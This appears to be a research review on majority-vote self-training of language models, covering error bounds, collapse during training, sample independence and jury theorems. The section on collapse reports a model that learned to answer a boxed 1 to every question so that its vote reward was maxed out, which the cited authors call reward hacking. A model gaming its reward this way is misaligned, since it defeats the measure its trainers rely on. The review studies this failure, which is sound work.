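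### What more samples cannot repair

If training seldom changes the model's most common answers, the damage it does depends on how many of them are wrong to begin with. Wang and colleagues separate this source of error from the error caused by drawing too few samples. For a question with two possible answers, let V be the probability that a vote of m samples picks the model's less common answer. The pseudo-label is wrong with probability V if the most common answer is right, and with probability 1 − V if it is wrong, since the vote then gives the right label only by picking the less common answer.

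The bound given earlier is V ≤ e^(−2mγ²), where γ (previously g) is the distance between per-question accuracy and one half. At γ = 0.1, the bound is 0.28 for m = 64 samples and 0.006 for m = 256.

Let α be the share of questions whose most common answer is wrong. If the model's probability of answering correctly is at least γ away from one half on every question, the average error rate of the pseudo-labels lies within e^(−2mγ²) of α. Suppose α is 0.30 and γ is 0.1. With m = 64 samples, the bound guarantees only that between 2 and 58 per cent of the labels are wrong on average. With 256 samples, the range narrows to between 29.4 and 30.6 per cent.

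The actual error rates are better than the bound. If the model's accuracy is 0.6 on 70 per cent of the questions and 0.4 on the rest, labels from single samples are wrong 46 per cent of the time. A vote of 64 samples reduces that to 32 per cent and a vote of 256 to 30 per cent, but more samples don't reduce it further. A larger training set doesn't help either, because α is a separate term in Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error and doesn't depend on the number of samples or questions.

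The decomposition applies only to a fixed model, so the pessimistic conclusion also depends on the convergence theorem, which assumes that each question's most common answer stays the same during training. Because α cannot be observed without an answer key, Wang and colleagues target the effects of sampling error with their repair method.

In their experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC with 16, 32 and 64 samples per vote, and larger votes gave steadier labels and steadier improvement. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did much worse on AIME 2025, where almost none of its pseudo-labels were correct at any stage. Its accuracy had little room to fall, dropping from 0.8 per cent to zero, but its samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers, with agreement climbing toward 100 per cent.

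### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, developed a method very similar to TTRL at about the same time and ran it for longer on larger sets of questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with votes of 32 samples and tested it on three benchmarks. Trained on 12,000 MATH problems or on 919 older AIME problems, it did about as well as a model trained on the true answers.

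The third training set was DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 competition problems. The vote-trained model at first kept pace with the model trained on true answers, roughly doubling its original accuracy. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then deteriorated badly, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Just as test accuracy fell, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose sharply. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed on MATH when training continued past two passes through the data.

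After 1,200 updates on DAPO, the model ended every response with a boxed 1, accompanied by unrelated words or symbols. One question asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The answer is 8, but the model's entire response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

If a model answers 1 in all 32 samples for every question, 1 always wins the vote and every sample earns full reward. Shafayat and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the measure. They expect it wherever giving one answer to everything is easier to learn than solving the problems.

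He and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. At first, the vote-trained model matched or beat one trained on true answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the test competitions fell. Reward accuracy, the share of samples that received the same reward they would have received under the true answer, also fell.

They then varied the settings to see whether better engineering would prevent the decline. When they split each batch of 64 questions into 64 separate updates, the model collapsed within 20 steps, probably because the later updates used samples drawn before the earlier ones had changed the model. Lower temperatures made training less stable, while a higher one delayed the decline but lowered the peak. When they combined the settings that had worked best, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four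 passes through the data.

Taking more samples per vote made training less stable, the opposite of what the jury theorem might lead one to hope. With 32 samples per vote the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it did so within 220, but with 8 or fewer it remained stable for a full pass through the data. He and colleagues attribute this to larger votes strengthening the majority's signal. The number of samples does not appear in their update formula, so the formula alone cannot explain the effect. A plausible reason is that on close questions small votes reward different answers at different times, so the updates partly cancel, while larger votes keep rewarding the same answer.

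### Why lock-in and collapse are different failures

He and colleagues treat these collapses as a consequence of their theorem, but the theorem describes lock-in, in which the model settles on its original leading answer to each question. Some of those answers are right, so a model that had only locked in on every question would keep an accuracy near its original modal-hit rate. The model that answered 1 to everything had instead abandoned its original leading answers, both right and wrong.

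The timing also does not fit lock-in through repeated votes on the same question. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 questions per update, so when their model peaked on DAPO, it had trained on fewer than 10,000 of the 17,398 questions, and probably on none of them twice.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues varied the number of training questions but always ran 600 updates of 32 questions each. Lock-in was most complete with only 32 questions, each of which went through 600 votes. The samples became almost unanimous, as the theorem predicts, yet the model did not collapse. Training on 128 questions was also stable. Every set of 512 or more questions led to reward hacking, including one of 16,384, where the model trained on each question about once.

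Shafayat and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The answers became nearly unanimous and accuracy held up. They argue that with a small set, the samples soon agree and training then stops changing the model. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the samples still differ, and training on each of these pushes the model toward agreement in general. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, an update that makes a stock answer more likely on one question can make it more likely on all the others.

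If that is right, collapse should depend on the changing model supplying its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by labelling the DAPO questions once, with votes from the original model, and training on those fixed labels. Training was far more stable and reached a similar accuracy, even though the wrong labels were all still there. A model that answers 1 to everything earns little reward when the labels can't shift to match it. Fixed labels don't always prevent collapse, though. He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch of old samples, one question at a time and with fixed labels, and accuracy on all three test competitions fell to zero.

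Besides the number of questions, their difficulty and the starting model also affect whether training collapses. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO, nearly 6,000 problems, for three passes without a collapse. On the full DAPO set, reward accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80 per cent throughout for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions. That run ended without a collapse, although He and colleagues call eventual collapse inevitable.

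Wang and colleagues' results with TTRL show the same mixture of influences. Their largest test set was 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On these questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score fell from 39.5 to 10.9 per cent and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's fell from 53.6 to 46.0, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct collapsed before the end of training. The two models with the highest starting scores improved, from 55.2 to 65.9 per cent and from 72.4 to 76.1.

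Someone without an answer key can detect a boxed-1 collapse by comparing the winning answers across questions, since unrelated problems should not all have the same solution. This comparison does not reveal when the model has locked in a wrong answer to an individual question.

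## The view that samples from one model are not independent voters

Other researchers object to counting 64 samples as 64 votes, as the hopeful view and the sharpening view both do. The samples all come from one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge, unlike Condorcet's jurors, who were different people. If the samples tend to share the same mistake, a vote among many of them may provide little more information than a single response.

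Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, makes the usual objection that a model given the same prompt repeats its systematic mistakes whatever the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). Nitarach measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If the errors of any two samples have correlation ρ, n samples are worth only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight samples are worth about 2.6 independent ones.

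Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, also holds that samples from one model share its blind spots. On hard MATH-500 problems, a single sample from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was right 64.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of 17 samples was right 63.9 per cent. Condorcet's formula gives about 89 per cent for 17 independent voters with the single-sample accuracy. Shu measured an error correlation of 0.66 between this model's samples, and correlations from 0.13 to 0.60 in three other experiments.

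*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) also concludes that more runs cannot remove a model's errors, because the errors are systematic rather than independent. In the study, language models stood in for individual voters. Anthropic's Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of the voters, and using five runs instead of one did not improve representation of the worst-served group.

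### An attempt to vary the votes

If responses share mistakes because they share a prompt, varying the prompt should make the majority vote more accurate. Nitarach tested this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad competition (AIMO 3), which sets 50 olympiad-level problems and allows five hours on one graphics processor. The system drew up to eight responses per problem from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at temperature 1. It stopped early if four agreed, and gave confident responses more weight in the vote. When every response used the same prompt, the system solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

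Nitarach then replaced some copies of the original prompt with three other prompts. One had instructions to try small cases first, another to work backwards from the constraints, and the third to classify the problem and recall a standard technique.

| Copies of the original prompt, out of eight | Problems solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 |
| 2 | 38 |

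The scores are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance, since each mixture ran once and landed within one standard deviation of the baseline. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. The experiment makes a large benefit from mixing prompts unlikely, but it could easily have missed a gain or loss of a point or two.

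Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling at temperature 1 already makes the errors uncorrelated, so varied prompts have nothing left to fix. The supporting evidence is a set of 19 correlation estimates, each from one model's responses to one problem, and all of them negative. But the estimator can produce nothing else. When v of N responses are right, it compares the share of pairs in which both are right with the square of v/N, and the algebra cancels:

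[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)] = −1/(N − 1)

The estimated correlation is always −0.143 for eight responses and −0.067 for sixteen, whatever the model did. One batch of responses to one problem cannot show whether the responses are correlated, because it provides only one estimate of the model's accuracy on that problem and nothing to compare it with. Nitarach is still probably right that the responses to each problem were uncorrelated, but the reason does not depend on this estimate.

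### Independence once the question is fixed

When a program requests 64 separate samples, the model processes the same prompt with the same weights 64 times, and the software makes fresh random choices each time. No response can affect another, so the samples are independent by construction. If the model has a 0.3 probability of answering the question correctly, that probability applies to every sample, regardless of how the other 63 turned out.

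Samples are independent even when a model nearly always makes the same mistake. If it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.999, five independent samples will all give that answer 99.5 per cent of the time, like five tosses of a very biased coin. Claude's near-unanimous runs therefore show that its probabilities were close to 0 or 1 for most voters, and are no evidence that one run influenced another. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* is right that further runs would not help, but the premise that fails is competence rather than independence, because the model is wrong more often than right on some voters.

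Bay and Yearick checked the construction against a public log in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, answered each MATH-500 problem 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session made its responses right or wrong together, a problem's success rate would vary between sessions more than expected by chance. The excess variation corresponded to a correlation of about 0.0007 between responses in the same session, which makes 64 samples equivalent to 61 independent ones.

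*Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) found the same with a different design. It queried eight language-model classifiers 100 times each on 20 prompts. On a fixed prompt, the average pairwise correlations between their answers lay between −0.10 and 0.15, and a test of joint independence failed on one prompt of the 20, about as many as chance would produce. When the paper pooled the same answers across all the prompts, the correlations reached 0.69.

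Some sampling procedures make a model's answers to the same question depend on one another. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a shortcut that collects the model's current answer at several points in one chain of reasoning. These answers share most of the preceding reasoning, so if an early step is wrong, they are likely to be wrong together. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, lists feedback between calls, hidden state that a server reuses, and correlated streams of random numbers as other sources of dependence.

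Random seeds can also link different questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had models answer whole benchmarks 30 to 100 times and looked for groups of questions that the models got right on the same passes. With a separate seed for every answer, none of 12 runs showed such groups, although the test would have missed a small cluster. When all the questions in a pass shared a seed, groups appeared clearly, because a random number that tends to produce the letter B on one question tends to produce it on others. In self-training, a shared seed would leave the votes on each question independent but could shift the votes on many questions in the same direction.

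### Correlation across questions

The correlations that Shu reports, and those that *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* found after pooling, are measured between samples across many questions, and they arise because questions differ in difficulty. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) explicitly assumes that the outputs of a group of models are independent given a single question, but that all the models do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. This shared difficulty produces a positive correlation over the whole set of questions.

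A short calculation gives the size of the correlation. Let q be the model's accuracy on a randomly chosen question. For two sampled answers to that question, let B₁ and B₂ equal 1 if the corresponding answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let μ be the average of q over all questions, which is pass@1.

- Each sample is right with probability q on the chosen question, so E[B₁] = E[B₂] = E[q] = μ.
- The samples are independent once the question is fixed, so both are right with probability q². Averaging over questions gives E[B₁B₂] = E[q²].
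- The covariance is E[B₁B₂] − E[B₁]E[B₂] = E[q²] − μ², which is the variance of q.

Dividing by the variance of a single score, μ(1 − μ), gives the correlation of correctness:

ρ = Var(q) / (μ(1 − μ))

The correlation cannot be negative, because a variance cannot be negative. It is zero only if the model is equally accurate on every question, and it reaches 1 if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the others wrong.

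Suppose a benchmark contains only two-option questions, and the model's accuracy is 0.9 on half of them and 0.3 on the other half. Then μ = 0.6 and E[q²] = (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45, so the variance is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09 and the correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

The samples are correlated only because each one gives evidence about whether the question is easy or hard. If all we know is that one sample was right, the question is easy with probability 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so a second sample is right with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the first sample was wrong, the same reasoning gives 0.375. If we already know that the question is hard, the second sample is right with probability 0.3 whether or not the first was.

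As with the earlier mixture of easy and hard questions, voting helps only on the easy ones, so its accuracy tends to 0.5 as the number of samples grows, below the 0.6 of a single sample. Accuracy is already down to 59.4 per cent with 3 samples, and it falls to 53.9 per cent with 11. Condorcet's theorem, applied to the average of 0.6, would instead predict that a large vote is almost certain to be right.

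One could explain this failure by saying that the samples are correlated or that the model's accuracy is below one half on some questions. In this example, both explanations describe the same spread of accuracies across questions, so an assessment of majority-vote self-training should not count them as two separate problems. Someone who has already accounted for the vote going wrong on the hard half of the benchmark has no reason to also treat the 64 votes on each question as only two or three.

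Shu's flat result has the same explanation. An error correlation of 0.66 with an average accuracy of 0.641 implies that per-question accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.39, out of a possible 0.48. GPT-4o-mini must have been almost always right on many of the problems and almost always wrong on many others, so voting could change few answers. Shu acknowledges that shared difficulty can contribute to these correlations and doesn't treat them as evidence of a cause. Panels of different models may have a further problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judge models had an average error correlation of 0.39, and shared difficulty explained only 6.8 per cent of their shortfall from Condorcet's prediction.

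On a fixed question, varying the prompt can change the model's accuracy, but it cannot make separately drawn samples more independent. If the model is right with probability 0.3 under one prompt and 0.9 under another, an even mixture is right 60 per cent of the time, so a majority vote over many samples will pick the right answer to a two-option question. If the same questions are hard under every prompt, mixing prompts does not help. The AIMO 3 scores are compatible with this second possibility, but there are too few of them to establish it.

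### What the effective number of samples measures

The formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) is correct, but it answers a different question from the one a vote poses. It comes from the variance of the share of samples that are right. Each of the n samples contributes a variance of μ(1 − μ), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of ρμ(1 − μ). Adding these and dividing by n² gives

Var(share right) = [μ(1 − μ)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

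For independent samples, the second bracket would be 1, so the correlated samples estimate μ as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples would. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same variance and concludes that adding voters does not by itself guarantee a more reliable majority.

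Bay and Yearick found a correlation between questions of about 0.40 in the five-session log, and between 0.41 and 0.61 in four other sets of samples, some with 10,000 responses per problem. At 0.40, no number of samples from one question can give more information about a model's accuracy on that type of question than 2.5 independent observations.

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate a model's accuracy on competition problems in general, its true average is 0.5, and the correlation between answers to the same problem is 0.40. With 30 problems and one sample from each, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points. With 64 samples from each, it is 5.8 points, and further samples barely reduce it because most of the remaining error comes from which problems the test happens to include. One sample from each of 120 problems would give a standard error of 4.6 points with 120 responses instead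 of 1,920.

The purpose of a vote is to find the model's most common answer to one question. The samples are independent on that question, so all 64 count as separate votes. Bay and Yearick state that the limit of 1/ρ applies to estimation, not to choosing an answer. The table, which again uses two options per question, shows why the outcome of a vote cannot be inferred from the correlation.

| Per-question accuracy | Average | Correlation ρ | Limit 1/ρ | Accuracy that voting approaches |
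|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every question | 0.60 | 0 | none | 1.00 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.6 on half | 0.75 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.3 on half | 0.60 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 0.50 |
| 1 on 30%, just above 0.5 on 60%, 0 on 10% | 0.60 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 0.90 |
| 1 on 30%, just below 0.5 on 60%, 0 on 10% | 0.60 | 0.375 | 2.7 | 0.30 |

If a model's accuracy is 0.9 on half the questions and 0.6 on the other half, its samples are positively correlated, but the accuracy of the majority vote still approaches 100 per cent as samples are added, because the model is right more often than wrong on every question. Treating those samples as eight or nine independent voters would wrongly cap the vote's accuracy at about 95 per cent. If the two accuracies are 0.9 and 0.3, the same method overestimates the vote's accuracy. Three independent voters, each with the average accuracy of 0.6, would be right 65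 per cent of the time, while the actual vote's accuracy falls towards 50 per cent as samples are added.

The last two rows come from Liu's result on what can be inferred from the average and the correlation together. With an average of 0.60 and a correlation of 0.375, a very large vote could be right on anything from 30 to 90 per cent of the questions. The result depends on the share of questions that a sample gets right more than half the time, which can't be determined from these two numbers. For open-ended questions, the correlation of correctness is even less informative, because it doesn't show whether the wrong samples give the same answer.

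### Older work on correlated votes

Theorists of juries dealt with correlated voters long before language models. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a version of Condorcet's theorem that uses only the correlations between pairs of voters. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate it as a lower bound on the probability of a correct majority:

P(correct majority) ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

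Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes, including the covariances between votes. If every voter has accuracy p above one half and every pair has correlation ρ, the bound approaches (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + ρp(1 − p)] as the group grows. This limit is 1 when the votes are uncorrelated, as in Condorcet's theorem, but only 0.10 when p = 0.6 and ρ = 0.375.

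That is only a lower bound. In the example with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, majority votes are right half the time, and Liu's calculation raises the guaranteed minimum to 0.30 by also using the fact that samples are independent once the question is fixed. Arrhenius and Markström stress that pairwise correlations leave out much of what determines a majority. They also point out that negative correlations improve the bound. If three jurors are each right two-thirds of the time, and exactly two of them are right on every question, the majority never errs. Separate samples from one model cannot provide this benefit, because their correlation across questions is never negative.

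Ladha's theorem does not explain why votes are correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe voter independence as "notoriously violated" and blame the assumption of independence for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. Their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry traces the violation to common causes. Jurors who vote in secret do not influence one another, but they have heard the same witnesses, so misleading evidence misleads many of them at once. Votes can therefore be correlated even when they are causally independent.

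The remedy is to condition on the common causes, which means considering the votes with the evidence and other shared influences held fixed. For a language model, the shared influences are the question, the prompt and the weights. The training data affects the samples only through the weights, so the samples are independent once all three are fixed.

Conditioning makes the competence premise harder to satisfy, because voters must be right more often than not in every circumstance instead of on average. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. In the example with an average accuracy of 0.6, the voters meet the competence premise when all the questions are pooled, but their votes are not independent. The votes can be treated as independent if each question is taken separately, but accuracy is then 0.3 on half the questions, so Condorcet's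 conclusion doesn't follow in either case.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's own theorem still assumes that votes are independent once the circumstances are fixed, but it weakens the competence premise. It requires only that, for every positive ε, circumstances that give voters an accuracy of 0.5 + ε be at least as probable as those that give them 0.5 − ε. Larger groups are then at least as reliable as smaller ones. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the probability that they make the two equally likely. On a benchmark of two-option questions, this limit is the modal-hit rate, the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, with ties counted as half.

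The example doesn't satisfy even the weaker premise, because an accuracy of 0.3 occurs on half the questions and an accuracy of 0.7 on none. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a vote over more samples will be more accurate, and in this case it is less accurate. A benchmark can satisfy the premise and still include many questions on which the majority vote is reliably wrong.

### What training adds

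Given the question and the weights, samples are independent as long as the weights stay the same, but in TTRL every vote changes them. The 64 samples within one round are still independent. Votes in different rounds are not, even on a single question of known difficulty, because earlier votes directly influence later ones, which is the kind of influence that secret ballots prevent.

The error bounds of Wang and colleagues assume a fixed model, so they apply to each majority vote separately, and the votes from a whole training run cannot be treated as one large jury.

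If a model is right with probability 0.52 on a two-option question, a majority vote of 64 samples is right only about 62 per cent of the time. If the model never changed, a majority of the 6,400 independent samples from 100 such votes would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that the model is trained after each vote, using the simplified update from earlier with β = 1. If the right answer wins the first vote, its probability rises to 0.75. If the wrong answer wins, its probability rises from 0.48 to 0.72, and the next vote will reverse the result less than once in a thousand times. The first vote therefore almost always determines the final answer, so the right answer wins in about 62 per cent of training runs, however many votes follow.

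Hwang and colleagues connect this behaviour to older mathematics on urns. In the simplest urn process, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, so early luck changes the odds of every later draw. In most of their simulated runs of majority-vote training, the leading answer last changed long before any answer reached the 95 per cent threshold for lock-in.

Smaller updates reduce the role of early luck. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' theory, the noise that can displace the leading answer shrinks with the square root of the step size. In their simulated example, a step one-quarter as large would cut the runner-up's chance of winning from 30 to about 15 per cent.

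Collecting all the votes before training, as Huang and colleagues did, avoids the dependence. Every label then comes from independent samples of one unchanged model, but the labels cannot improve as the model does.

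## How often the most common answer is wrong

Supporters of all three views agree that a vote over many samples gives the wrong answer when the model's most common answer is wrong. They disagree about how many questions are like this, and whether someone without an answer key could recognise them. In measurements so far, the share has ranged from about 3 per cent of a benchmark to almost 70 per cent, depending on the model and the questions.

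### Measured modal-hit rates

Researchers estimate the modal-hit rate, the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct, by measuring the accuracy of a vote large enough that adding more answers no longer changes the result.

Bay and Yearick sampled Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 256 times on each problem in MATH-500. A single sample was right about 27 per cent of the time. Majority-vote accuracy levelled off at 45 per cent by about 64 samples, so the most common answer was wrong on 55 per cent of the problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, climbed to 88 per cent. On 43 per cent of the problems, therefore, the vote was wrong although at least one sample was right, and majority-vote training would have given the correct samples no reward.

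One half is a poor threshold here. The model's accuracy was above one half, as Condorcet's condition requires, on only 20 per cent of the problems, yet the vote got 45 per cent right. On the additional 25 per cent, the correct answer was the most likely one but had a probability below one half. The many-answer theorem allows this when errors are spread across different wrong answers.

Bay and Yearick also analysed logs with 10,000 samples per problem on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 100 per cent and a vote accuracy of 87 per cent, and the 70-billion-parameter version had 100 and 97 per cent. The smaller model's most common answer was therefore wrong on about one problem in eight, although at least one of its samples was correct on nearly all of those problems.

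The most common answer is wrong much more often on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question and found that the most common answer was wrong on 63.1 per cent of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 68.7 per cent for Llama-3-8B. Voting still beat single samples on average, by 2.7 and 4 points, even though it lowered accuracy on 56.6 and 65.7 per cent of the questions. Both can be true because most of the losses are small. If a single sample is right 10 per cent of the time, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most 10 points, but if the correct answer leads with 40 per cent, voting can raise it by up to 60.

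Llama-3-8B's single-sample accuracy was 27.3 per cent, barely above guessing, so its result reflects the model's weakness at the task more than the effect of voting. Qwen2.5-7B, at 34.2 per cent, is the better example.

### Why wrong answers cluster

On open-ended questions, one mistake is often much more tempting than the rest, so wrong samples can agree with each other, which they would seldom do if errors were random slips. Suppose a driver covers 60 kilometres at 60 km/h and returns at 30 km/h. The average speed is 40 km/h, because the 120 kilometres take three hours. Every solver who simply averages the two speeds gets 45, however they word the working. Varied reasoning spreads out the wrong answers only if the samples go wrong in different places.

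Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Too Consistent to Detect* that repeated errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data or from biases that later fine-tuning introduces, but they did not test either explanation. In multiple-choice tests, the question writers themselves supply the tempting wrong answers, and Bahuguna notes that GPQA's writers tried to make the wrong options plausible.

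A model may also favour an option because of its position in the list. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions and drew 50 samples for each ordering. The majority-vote accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and it settled on the same answer in every ordering, regardless of its letter, for only 35 per cent of the questions. The larger gpt-4.1 fell from 46 to 39 per cent and kept its answer on 56 per cent. The drops in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few questions, but some of the original agreement evidently came from a preference for a letter.

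Some apparent errors probably come from faults in the test. Ding found GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or mislabelled, including one where the models consistently gave a different answer from the official key. Such questions inflate any count of confident mistakes.

### Reasoning makes errors fewer and more alike

Models that reason at length before answering make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes could be either more or less scattered across different wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this with Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training data and much else. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models still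 wrote some working, using about 1,400 tokens per answer compared with 6,300 with it on.

Althoubi sampled the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models. Each answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples.

To measure clustering, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong samples drawn from the same question give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

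C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the wrong answers.

In the earlier example of sixteen samples, the correct answer got four votes and the wrong answers got seven, three, one and one, so C = (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(12 × 11) = 0.36. If the twelve wrong votes had split evenly among the four wrong answers, C would have been 0.18 and the correct answer would have won with four votes to three for each wrong answer.

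The table gives the average index over questions with at least two wrong samples, and the percentage of all questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 size | Collision index, thinking off → on | Under half correct, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11.4 → 3.4 |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.8 → 3.0 |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 79.8 → 17.0 |
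| AIME | 32B | 0.10 → 0.19 | 78.7 → 13.9 |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 → 0.25 | 30.5 → 6.0 |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47.0 → 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 → 0.74 | 38.8 → 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21.4 → 15.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 → 0.77 | 18.6 → 11.4 |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If the mode made no difference and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they all use the same two models, and only six of the increases individually exceed sampling error. Even so, it is hard to attribute increases in all ten to chance.

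A more serious worry is that thinking mode solves the easier questions, leaving only the hardest ones in its average. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes produced at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions to use. The index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12, compared with 0.13 before the restriction.

Over the same ten comparisons, the average share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct fell from 36.9 to 13.6 per cent. This second effect changes vote accuracy more than the first. On MATH-500, turning thinking on raised the accuracy of an eight-sample vote from 89.4 to 96.4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 89.8 to 97.0 per cent for the larger one. Voting removed about 30 per cent of single-sample errors in both modes, so it added fewer points with thinking on only because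 there were fewer errors to remove.

When errors do cluster, a correct minority is less likely to win. On questions that the 8-billion-parameter model got right in one to three samples out of eight, the vote was right 6.7 per cent of the time with thinking on and 13.0 per cent with it off. For the larger model, it was right 14.9 and 20.1 per cent of the time. Too few questions qualified for the difference to be reliable. Still, Llama-3.2-1B's vote was right on more than a third of the problems it solved at least once but no more than half the time. The comparison is loose because Althoubi's cut-off is stricter and two of the five benchmarks are multiple choice, but one half may be closer to the real threshold for strong models than for weak ones.

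In self-training, a model that reasons at length should produce fewer wrong pseudo-labels, but the wrong ones should start with larger leads, which are harder for later votes to overturn.

### What agreement reveals

Wrong answers would do less harm if they won the vote narrowly, because the margin is visible without an answer key. Across a whole benchmark, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. A standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For the Qwen3 models Althoubi tested, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.89 on the other four benchmarks. Agreement was slightly less informative with thinking on, as expected if reasoning makes errors more alike.

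On harder questions, high agreement among samples can be a weak sign that an answer is correct. Ding collected 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, 50 for each question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80 per cent of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. Of all its most common answers, 52 per cent were wrong, so keeping only the high-agreement ones would have reduced the error rate by just four points. The same filter would have reduced gpt-4.1-mini's error rate on these questions from 48 to 36 per cent.

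The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record which version of each model they used. Ding reran the test with fixed versions on 48 questions and again found that gpt-4.1 agreed with itself more than the smaller model did but was no more accurate. The 48 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for self-training, because those prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning. In a separate comparison, asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 per cent. In a small check of newer models, with ten samples per question, the rate was 36 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

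The results from Bahuguna's smaller models, which did reason before answering, show that agreement among samples can be of little help near the limit of a model's knowledge. The table groups the GPQA-Diamond questions by the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

| Winner's share of the samples | Qwen2.5-7B: winner correct | Llama-3-8B: winner correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 33.9% of 56 questions | 30.4% of 79 |
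| 50 to 75% | 27.7% of 83 | 33.3% of 84 |
| 75 to 100% | 52.5% of 59 | 28.6% of 35 |

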